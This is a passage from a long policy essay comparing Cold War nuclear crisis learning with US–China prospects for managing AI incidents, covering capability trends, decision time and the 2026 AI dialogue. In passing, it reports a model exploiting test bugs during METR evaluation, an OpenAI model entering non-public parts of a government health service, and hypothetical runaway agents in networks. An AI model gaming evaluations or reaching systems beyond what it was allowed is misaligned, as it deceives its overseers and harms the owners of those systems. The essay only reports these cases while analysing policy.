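Even if AI incidents become easier to interpret, AI will still differ from nuclear weapons because its harms come with its benefits. Washington and Moscow could stop testing bombs in the atmosphere in 1963 without closing a factory or a hospital, but a government that restricts a powerful AI model may lose medical research and software repairs along with the danger. The benefits are also often more visible than the risks, since companies can count sales and hours saved, while nobody can count the catastrophes that caution has prevented. Two governments could accept the same facts about the harm and still make different choices because one of them needs the economic growth more.

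The other difference is that the gravest claims about AI concern systems nobody has built. People also worried about nuclear weapons before they existed, and Brodie was already writing about rockets with a range of thousands of miles. But the American investigators could estimate what an atomic bomb would do to New York from what one had done to Hiroshima, by comparing the cities' buildings and population density. Researchers can extend current trends in AI capabilities, but they have no comparably reliable way to predict how a system far more capable than people would behave once nobody could switch it off. An accident with a weaker system would give them some evidence, though sceptics could reasonably ask whether it applied to the stronger one.

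## How much time learning took and how much AI leaves

An accident with a weak AI system is a useful warning only if governments have time to act on it before a much stronger system arrives. They need months or years between crises to study what happened and change their procedures. Leaders also need time to decide during a crisis, when they may have only hours or minutes. AI could shorten both periods, but for different reasons.

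### How long the superpowers took

The Cold War gives some idea of how long rivals need between crises.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---:|
| First Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 13 years |
| End of the Cuban crisis, 28 October 1962 | Hotline agreement, 20 June 1963 | 235 days |
| End of the Cuban crisis, 28 October 1962 | Accidents Measures Agreement, 30 September 1971 | 8 years 11 months |
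| Bomber crash near the *Essex*, May 1968 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, May 1972 | 4 years |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | Agreement on the risk reduction centres, September 1987 | 3 years 10 months |

These intervals include a lot of waiting, so the table exaggerates how long it takes to learn. The Accidents Measures Agreement came nine years after the Cuban missile crisis, but nobody needed that long to realize that an accidental explosion could start a war. The agreement came out of the arms talks, which only began in 1969.

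Two governments starting from nothing would probably have taken longer than the 235 days between the end of the crisis and the hotline agreement. Washington and Moscow had both raised the idea of faster communications before the crisis, and they had been rival nuclear powers for 13 years.

### How fast AI abilities grow

The usual measure of AI progress for this purpose is the time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed it after timing experts on software and research tasks. The best systems at the time succeeded half the time on tasks that took experts about 50 minutes, and this time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

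Most later estimates show faster progress. METR (2026) repeated the exercise with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found a much shorter doubling time for recent years. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to hacking, using an 80 per cent success rate. The research firm Lyptus also studied hacking, with ten security professionals as testers, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

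The last column below shows how many times longer the horizon would grow in the 235 days it took to agree on the hotline. This equals 2^(235/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 235 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software, since 2019 (METR) | 196 days | 2.3 times |
| Software, since 2023 (METR) | 131 days | 3.5 times |
| Software, since 2024 (METR) | 89 days | 6.3 times |
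| Hacking, as estimated in November 2025 (AISI) | 8 months | 2.0 times |
| Hacking, as estimated in February 2026 (AISI) | 4.7 months | 3.1 times |
| Hacking, since 2024 (The Decoder) | 5.7 months | 2.6 times |

If an AI incident frightened two governments into an agreement as quickly as the Cuban missile crisis did, the best AI systems at the signing might handle tasks two to six times as long as those the best systems could handle at the time of the incident. At the fast end, if the best systems could do half a day's work when the incident happened, the best systems at the signing could do about three days' work.

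Even specialists have trouble keeping up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she recounts that a new model reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and her forecast already looked much too conservative. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was unclear how far off her forecast was.

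### What a time horizon leaves out

We can't tell from a longer horizon how much more dangerous a system is. The explosive power of the largest American bombs also grew exponentially, rising more than a thousandfold between Hiroshima and the Castle Bravo test in 1954, or doubling about every ten months on average. But the first bomb had already destroyed most of a city, and one a thousand times as powerful did not make war a thousand times as bad.

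Writing for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors warns that horizons differ widely between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a system operates a computer by looking at the screen. One leading model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

The measure is an even weaker guide to military use. An officer could not rely on a warning system that was right half the time, and researchers cannot yet measure horizons at 99 per cent reliability, which would take about 300 varied tasks of each length. Most of the test tasks are also self-contained, whereas a military system faces an enemy trying to fool it. AISI similarly cautions that its results do not show how well AI would do against defended networks.

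Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests so often that the result depended heavily on how the testers counted those attempts.

For these reasons, extending the trend over the nearly nine years between Cuba and the 1971 agreement makes no sense. A 12-hour horizon that doubled every four months for that long would reach about 700,000 working years, or about 600 at the slower rate since 2019. Neither figure describes anything a system could do, because long projects need people to work together and change their plans, and the test suite has no tasks of that kind.

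### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate what faster progress might do to governments by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. On that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing the nuclear torpedo.

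The danger comes from the things that don't speed up. If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, history would turn out the same, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining a century in which technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required them to give 15 days' notice.

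If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. With the same clerks and cables, Khrushchev's letter of 26 October would still have taken nearly twelve hours to arrive, which is more than a third of that time. The two governments would then have had 24 days to agree on the hotline before the world had changed as much as it had by June 1963, when they actually agreed on it.

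MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is likely. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. On their estimates, the computing power needed to run AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold, so the amount of research AI could do grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at close to the AI rate.

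The weakest step is from research effort to inventions. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. This matters for learning because a rival's army becomes more dangerous when it fields a new weapon, which may be years after an AI system designs it. Software is an exception, since a government can copy a new hacking tool to its whole cyber force in an afternoon.

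### Fast and slow forecasts

The strongest recent evidence that AI is advancing quickly comes from a study METR carried out inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that forecast.

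Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi nevertheless wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives the development of better AI, less than a year away.

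The case for a slower pace rests on how AI performs in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. This progress is fast, but it suggests a horizon of only a few hours on real work, when the best systems had managed 12 hours or more in METR's tests. The technology writer Naam argues from data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between the forecasts and the real world is growing. The research institute Epoch AI had earlier asked why systems with hour-long horizons had not taken over tasks like writing emails, most of which take less than an hour.

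METR's latest tests, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), offer evidence for both sides. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Developers can train a model on coding or mathematics by having a computer check its answers, but they can't easily do this for the choice of a research question.

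Forecasts of when AI will do most work better than people therefore vary widely. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects rapid change fairly soon. Yet the METR author notes that changing one parameter in its model, how much easier each doubling is than the last, can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which researchers gave even odds of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The median respondent put the chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that point at only 20 per cent. Rendall and colleagues note that estimated arrival dates have quickly moved earlier since then.

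If the slow forecasts of AI progress are right, Washington and Beijing may have longer to learn than the 13 years between the first Soviet nuclear test and the Cuban missile crisis. But this is less reassuring for hacking, which could cause a crisis between governments and will probably be among the AI abilities that improve fastest, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked.

### Buying time

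Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI development to slow down. Other AI executives have joined a call to slow research, and OpenAI has abandoned plans to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

One extra year would have been enough for the Cold War hotline agreement but not for any of the others in the table. If horizons double every four months, a year without progress would also leave the best systems with an eighth of the horizon they would otherwise have had, so whatever governments agreed that year would be less out of date.

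Withholding a finished model does much less, because the company still has it and may use it to build the next one. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was higher than an earlier company figure because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. If companies keep their best systems to themselves, Beijing will also find it harder to know how far ahead the Americans are, and may assume the worst.

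Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested another way to buy time, in which the United States races to build a lead and then uses part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war, and could then intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. A rival that sees the leader slow down also has a strong reason to catch up, unless the two have agreed to slow down together. It is unclear whether each side could verify that the other was complying with a joint pause. Even if they could, Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

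Time also helps only if leaders use it to learn. In 1969, seven years after the Cuban missile crisis, Nixon still ordered a secret nuclear alert.

### Do frightened governments learn quickly?

Cold War averages may be a poor guide, because a government can learn much faster after a bad enough fright. The Politburo changed its rules on stray aircraft twelve weeks after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner. Gorbachev took about four months after Reykjavik to stop linking intermediate-range missiles to Reagan's shield, which was complex learning. Companies can react quickly too. OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and that growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident in July. This shows more effort, but not yet what the effort achieved.

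In most of these cases, one side changed its own mind or procedures. Agreement with a rival took longer, even when both sides had been frightened or had lost people. After the bomber crash near the *Essex*, Moscow took two and a half years to accept naval talks.

Quick lessons are also more likely to be wrong. The *Saturday Evening Post* published its misleading account of the Cuban crisis within two months, and Harold Brown's early confidence that NORAD had solved its problem lasted less than seven months.

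But a lesson learned quickly can last a long time if it doesn't depend on the state of the technology. The hotline only carried messages, so it worked as well when missiles had ten warheads as when they had one. The 1972 arms limits became outdated much faster because they restricted the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The same is probably true of AI. A duty to tell a rival about a runaway agent in its networks would still make sense if horizons grew sixfold during the negotiations, but a rule that applied only to systems above a certain test score might be obsolete before anyone signed it.

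The objection is therefore half right. Frightened governments can learn fast enough to set up communication channels and procedures, even at AI's present pace. They are less likely to agree in time on limits to what AI systems can do.

### Time to decide in a crisis

President Kennedy had six days between learning about the missiles in Cuba and announcing the quarantine. Robert Kennedy later wrote that if the president and his advisers had needed to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks" (quoted in MacAskill and Moorhouse).

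Later decisions were much faster. In October 1973 the White House took less than eight hours to alert American forces and answer Brezhnev, and in November 1979 NORAD's officers dismissed a false warning of attack within six minutes. Long before AI, missiles had left very little time for some decisions.

Military AI could shorten decision time further by speeding up conventional war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains that armed forces want AI partly to act at "machine speed", before an opponent can respond. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may worry that it won't have time to make a considered decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch them as soon as it sees a warning, or let commanders in the field decide. People under time pressure also rely more on snap judgements, and may be quicker to accept a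 machine's recommendations.

Hacking adds to the pressure because AI systems that succeed at a task usually finish it much faster than a person would. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six out of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network and the model started with access to it. An attack like this could be over before any minister heard about it. That may give leaders more time to respond, since there is little point in rushing to stop an attack that has already finished. They might still rush if the attack hit nuclear command systems, for fear that they would lose the ability to retaliate if they waited.

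AI can also give leaders more time. Software could now translate a letter like Khrushchev's in seconds, and better analysis of satellite images might reveal preparations for an attack days earlier. Even automatic retaliation could give leaders more time to decide. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because retaliation will follow even if he waits and is killed. But an error in the system could start a nuclear war.

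Governments probably won't hand over such decisions carelessly, because leaders like to keep their options open and armed forces test critical systems thoroughly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the choice will depend mainly on how confident a government is in its second-strike forces. A government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike will be more tempted by risky automation. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI might create this fear by making it easier to find submarines and mobile missiles, and that even a mistaken fear could make a government quick to fire.

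How well people use the machines will also depend on experience. Users tend to trust a new technology too much at first and sometimes too little later, until they learn what it can do. An officer who has used the same radar for ten years knows its faults. Anthropic released the model with the 12-hour horizon two and a half months after the one it replaced. If armed forces updated their systems nearly as often, officers might face a crisis with a machine whose mistakes they had not had time to discover.

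## What Washington and Beijing have learned from their own crises

The United States and China have had several military crises since 1999, none of which came close to nuclear war or involved AI. But in most of them, one government had to explain an accident to a suspicious rival, as Washington or Beijing would have to do if one of its AI systems broke into the other's networks.

### The embassy in Belgrade, 1999

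On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the target, mistaking the building for a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. The CIA's maps did not show that the Chinese embassy had moved. President Clinton apologised. A direct telephone line had linked the two presidents since 1998, but Jiang Zemin refused to take Clinton's call for a week. Beijing also broke off military contacts and talks on arms control.

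In June an American diplomat, Thomas Pickering, flew to Beijing to explain the mistake in detail, but Chinese officials rejected his account. They found it hard to believe that such an advanced military had got an address wrong. Washington later paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families, and the CIA dismissed an officer. Many people in China still think the attack was deliberate.

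The Americans did some simple learning when they corrected their lists of buildings that pilots must not hit. Chinese leaders mostly concluded that American intentions were hostile. The case gives reason to doubt that a hotline would calm an AI crisis, because Washington had a working line and a true explanation, and neither helped much.

### The collision near Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, at first had trouble getting senior Chinese officials to talk to him. The crew went home after he signed a letter in which Washington said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing, but did not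 apologise for the flight itself.

After the collision, Washington concluded that Chinese pilots flew too close, as it had complained the previous December, while Beijing blamed American spy flights near its coast. Both explanations fit the collision, but Washington wanted safer interceptions and Beijing wanted the flights to end.

The best evidence of learning from the two crises is in the work of specialists. Chinese writing on crisis management grew quickly afterwards, and in 2006 Michael Swaine and Zhang Tuosheng edited a book in which American and Chinese authors examined both cases. The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston surveyed the Chinese literature in the *Naval War College Review* in 2016 and found that it shared many principles with American writing, such as limiting one's aims and keeping communication open. He was less confident that these principles would guide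 China's conduct, partly because Chinese military texts also stress seizing the initiative.

### The encounter rules of 2014

In August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew within about ten metres of an American patrol aircraft. That November, when President Obama visited Beijing, the two defence ministries announced two memoranda. One covered notifying each other of major military activities, and the other set rules for encounters between ships, with a section on aircraft added in 2015. Like the American–Soviet naval agreement of 1972, the rules call for crews to keep a safe distance and avoid simulated attacks, but they are not legally binding.

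Their effect seems to have depended on politics. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. It reported a sharp drop after Presidents Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. Chinese pilots probably knew throughout that close passes were dangerous and were following orders, so the improvement looks more like adaptation to a better relationship than learning.

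### The cut channels and the balloon

Beijing suspended the military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that officers made only limited use of it afterwards.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Beijing called it a civilian airship that had blown off course, while Washington said it was for spying. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day. China's defence ministry declined, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Biden later said that Xi had not known where the balloon was. If so, Xi also needed information quickly when his government declined the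 call.

There is little sign that either government changed its beliefs because of the balloon. Military contacts resumed nine months later alongside a general improvement in relations, and Beijing got a summit in exchange.

### Why Beijing distrusts hotlines and crisis rules

Many Chinese officials think rules for safe encounters make it easier for the United States to operate near China. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in Biden's White House, said they compared such rules to giving seat belts to speeding drivers. If the risk of a collision makes Washington hesitate to send a plane, Beijing has some reason to leave the risk in place. The incentives were different in the Cold War, when Soviet and American ships shadowed each other on roughly equal terms.

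Chinese authors also put more weight on who caused a crisis. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University has argued that Chinese leaders want to establish right and wrong early, while Americans tend to go straight to the practical problem, such as getting a crew home. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, speaking to Global Times (2026) about new American limits on chips, accepted that the two countries must manage their differences but said Washington should address the problems it had introduced. On this view, a phone call is of little use if it doesn't address the cause of the crisis.

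Beijing also cuts contact as a punishment. It suspended military contacts in 1999 and 2022, and in 2008 and 2010 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The threat of suspension is more effective if Washington values the channel. The silences may also have a less deliberate cause. A Chinese officer who answers the phone may have no authority to say anything until the leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days.

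*中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published on 12 November in the state newspaper China Daily, makes the same complaint about AI. It supports dialogue but accuses Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting China's access to technology.

### Why Washington reads silence as recklessness

Americans who learned crisis management from the Cuban missile crisis expect responsible governments to make fast, private contact in an emergency. Campbell said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used its hotlines to China, they had rung for hours in an empty room. An American official takes such silence to mean that the other government has lost control of its forces or is trying to frighten its opponent, and may not consider that it is still deciding what to say.

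Both sides can therefore make a crisis worse while behaving sensibly by their own standards. When Beijing stays silent to show that it is serious, Washington becomes more alarmed and prepares its forces, which confirms Beijing's view of Washington. A week of silence did limited harm in 1999 because the bombs had already fallen. It might do much more harm if an AI agent were still moving through a hospital's computers while officials in one capital waited for instructions.

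Americans have also been cautious about rules. Pedrozo's article on the 1972 naval agreement describes how well it worked, but he opposed a similar agreement with China, partly because he thought it would give the Chinese navy a status it had not earned.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

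Biden and Xi did agree on one limit that year. When they met in Lima in November, they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so each knew that the other had accepted it publicly. But the promise required little of either government, and it had no means of verification.

### The agreement of September 2026

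The AI talks resumed under President Trump as part of the trade negotiations. On 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York (The Straits Times, *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The officials who had met in Geneva came from foreign policy and security posts, so much of whatever they had learned about each other was probably lost.

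Trump and Xi then met in Washington. As the summit was ending, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. The next day, 26 September, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and continue the dialogue. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

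That work led to the first meeting of a military working group on crisis communication and prevention, held in Washington on 2–3 November. A Pentagon official responsible for China policy led the American side, and a senior colonel led the Chinese. UA.News reports that they discussed further channels and ways to exchange information quickly, and that the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. The two governments are also preparing a memorandum on the subject. The working group is a partial restart, because the two militaries had held a video meeting of a crisis communications working group in October 2020, less than two years before Beijing cut the channels.

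### Bessent's speech and the November dialogue

On 10 November Bessent told the anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the two countries were setting up a direct way to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents. He said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for broader cooperation in trade, technology and culture and for careful handling of differences, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

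There seem to be no public reports of whether the promised November dialogue took place or fell through. Bessent had spoken of discussing AI in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The leaders did discuss AI there, but that was not the technical exchange Bessent had described. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the confirmed date of a separate round. On 24 November, the caption to an opinion article, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as due that month.

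### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions, which is a much weaker limit. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the rule also leaves unclear whether a person must confirm every strike or an officer could approve a whole operation and let machines choose each target.

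According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Global Times, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the report did not mention military decisions. Bessent may have reported a private exchange accurately, or Xi may have meant something more general than Bessent heard. The 2024 Lima statement was narrower, but both sides published it.

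Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China, and notes that he gave no details.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
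| Matters for discussion | Tests before release, human authority, incident warnings | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Use by armed forces | Humans must take part in military decisions | AI must stay under human control |

American and Chinese officials have not agreed on a name for the technology, and they may also struggle to write a list of the incidents they must report. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US agree on $30 billion tariff reduction and AI dialogue* (2026), and continued to use its own.

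Xi and Trump also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen for about 90 minutes. The three declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Reagan and Gorbachev had said the same about nuclear war in 1985, which was useful because each had doubted that the other would agree to it. In 2026 the three governments learned little from repeating the statement, because they had already signed it with Britain and France in January 2022, and the following month Putin invaded Ukraine and put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert.

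### The incident channel and the hotline of 1963

An annex to the 1963 hotline agreement specified the route of the cables, the equipment and how to divide the costs. The line went into service 71 days after the signing. On 10 November, 45 days after the announcement of the AI incident channel, Bessent said the two countries were still building it.

Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observes that the governments also haven't said who would answer, or what either should do after a warning.

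Leaders in Washington and Moscow could use the hotline whenever they liked, so it never needed a definition of a crisis. Washington and Beijing already have a similar line. The new channel is harder to make work because it must get one government to tell the other about something the other may not have noticed. That makes it closer to the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents.

Deciding who answers is also harder than it was in 1963. A missile crew reports to its government, but an AI company may learn before its government does that its agents have broken into someone's network. OpenAI has said that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, OpenAI would have had to tell Washington before Washington could tell Beijing. A warning from the Treasury, which leads the American side of the dialogue, might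 then reach a Chinese economic official who has no authority over the armed forces.

The next steps matter most if the receiving government suspects an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who supports the channel, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an intrusion was not deliberate. Judging by the Belgrade embassy bombing, an apology and an internal investigation would not be enough. It would help more if the sender could stop the agent while the receiving government watched, and give the other side's engineers enough technical data to check the story. Governments will hesitate to share this data because it could expose weaknesses in their own systems. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

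A modest channel could still be worth having. Suppose Washington reports an escaped agent, and Beijing later finds strange software in a power station that behaves in the same way. Beijing would then have at least one innocent explanation to test, rather than having to start from suspicion.

### Learning, adaptation or summit diplomacy

The older military record shows some simple learning. Officers and scholars in both countries came to understand how a collision can become a diplomatic crisis, and they wrote rules to prevent that. But neither government gave up its own belief about what causes the danger, and Beijing has repeatedly cut off military contact to punish Washington. Shared learning has not gone as far as it did between the American and Soviet navies, which kept meeting every year through the worst tensions of the early 1980s.

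In the case of the AI agreements of 2026, the first difficulty is identifying someone whose beliefs changed. Trump is the most likely candidate. He had resisted regulation, but on 20 November he said that super intelligence "may be too super". The remark came after a summer of incidents with AI agents and amid a series of US technical outages that had led him to replace the White House cyber director. But his public remarks are weak evidence of his beliefs, because he was promoting his own summit and, according to VOA, had also promised in Shenzhen to oppose "anything to control or stifle" the technology. We know even less about what Xi believes.

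Other explanations for the agreements fit at least as well. Chan thinks Trump feels free to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead, which would be adaptation. China has an interest in protecting the trade truce and slowing new limits on chips. The two presidents had also arranged to meet four times in one year and needed something to announce each time. Promises about AI suit this purpose because they sound important but commit neither side to much until someone defines them.

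The agreements are therefore mostly summit diplomacy so far, with some adaptation. They could still lead to learning, as the 1972 naval agreement did. It also came during a summit, and officers then learned from the yearly reviews it set up. Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before their first AI crisis. The most persuasive sign of learning would be if one side warned the other about a small incident, and got an answer, while the two governments were quarrelling about something else.

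For now the arrangement depends heavily on Xi and Trump, who has about two years left in office. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Trump telling Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things".

### The December meeting in Miami

Xi and Trump are due to meet again at the G20 summit on 14–15 December, at Trump's golf resort near Miami. The public preparations are mostly about trade. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Beijing has postponed its ban on selling several of these minerals to the United States only until 27 January. Washington has proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and threatened to raise it to 40 per cent if the talks fail, according to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026).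 Trump has not said whether he and Xi will work on their guardrails at the meeting.

The AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, so it might end if they collapse. Bessent and He Lifeng lead both, and a government that wanted to punish the other over tariffs could also stop answering questions about AI.

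## Learning without living through a crisis

Washington and Beijing have learned little from their military crises, and neither would want a grave AI crisis just to learn more. They might instead learn vicariously, from someone else's experience or from a simulation. If this works well enough, premise 3 of the learning argument is too strict, because rivals could become careful without a survivable crisis.

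Leaders have sometimes learned without living through a crisis. Reports on the hydrogen bomb shook Eisenhower and Churchill, and Kennedy learned from reading about the outbreak of war in 1914. But a substitute for a crisis has to change someone's beliefs and reach the people who make decisions, in both countries. The Cuban missile crisis did this in less than two weeks because the decision-makers themselves were frightened.

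### Why second-hand lessons are weak

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that an event influences a leader most if he took part in it, it came early in his career, and it mattered greatly to his country. A report about someone else's crisis usually meets none of these conditions. But Jervis also thought that people pay more attention to what happened than to why, so the lessons that last longest may not be the most accurate.

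Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) shows both problems in the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops. Khong found that the comparison with Korea influenced officials most. They took from it that American force could save the South, but also that too heavy an attack on the North might bring in China. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had run Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began. George Ball, his deputy, pointed instead to France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954, but he did not convince his colleagues.

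A common remedy for bad analogies is to write down how the two cases differ. McGeorge Bundy did this in a June 1965 memorandum comparing the French and American positions in Vietnam, and concluded that the United States was much better placed. Many of the differences he listed were real but mattered less than he thought. The French defeat was the more useful precedent, but American officials gave more weight to the Korean War, which Americans had fought themselves.

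Nobody has lived through an AI crisis between governments, so at first officials will have less personal experience to weigh against second-hand lessons. But they will still remember other crises. A Chinese official who remembers the US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade may doubt an American report of a runaway AI agent, even if he has read many studies of AI accidents.

### Ideas that passed between specialists

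Exchange between experts is slow, but it had one major success in the Cold War. In a 1992 article on cooperation, Emanuel Adler traced modern arms control to a small community of American strategists and scientists in the late 1950s. They took their ideas into the Kennedy administration, and the ideas later reached Soviet specialists through conferences and negotiations.

Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missile defence without first going through a crisis over it. In June 1967, Robert McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defence would speed up the arms race. Kosygin replied that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. Five years later, the two governments signed a treaty limiting each of them to two defensive sites. But Moscow also had reason to fear that American defences would turn out better than its own, so some of the Soviet change was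 probably adaptation rather than learning.

Experts can also fail to agree when their governments don't want them to. During the test moratorium of 1958–61, Eisenhower hoped that American and Soviet scientists could settle how to detect secret nuclear tests, because he thought reasonable scientists should agree on the facts. McDonnell reports that the Soviet scientists, under political pressure, instead used their training to attack the American arguments. The Americans had entered the moratorium on scientific advice that cheating would be easy to detect, but that advice was later shown to be wrong.

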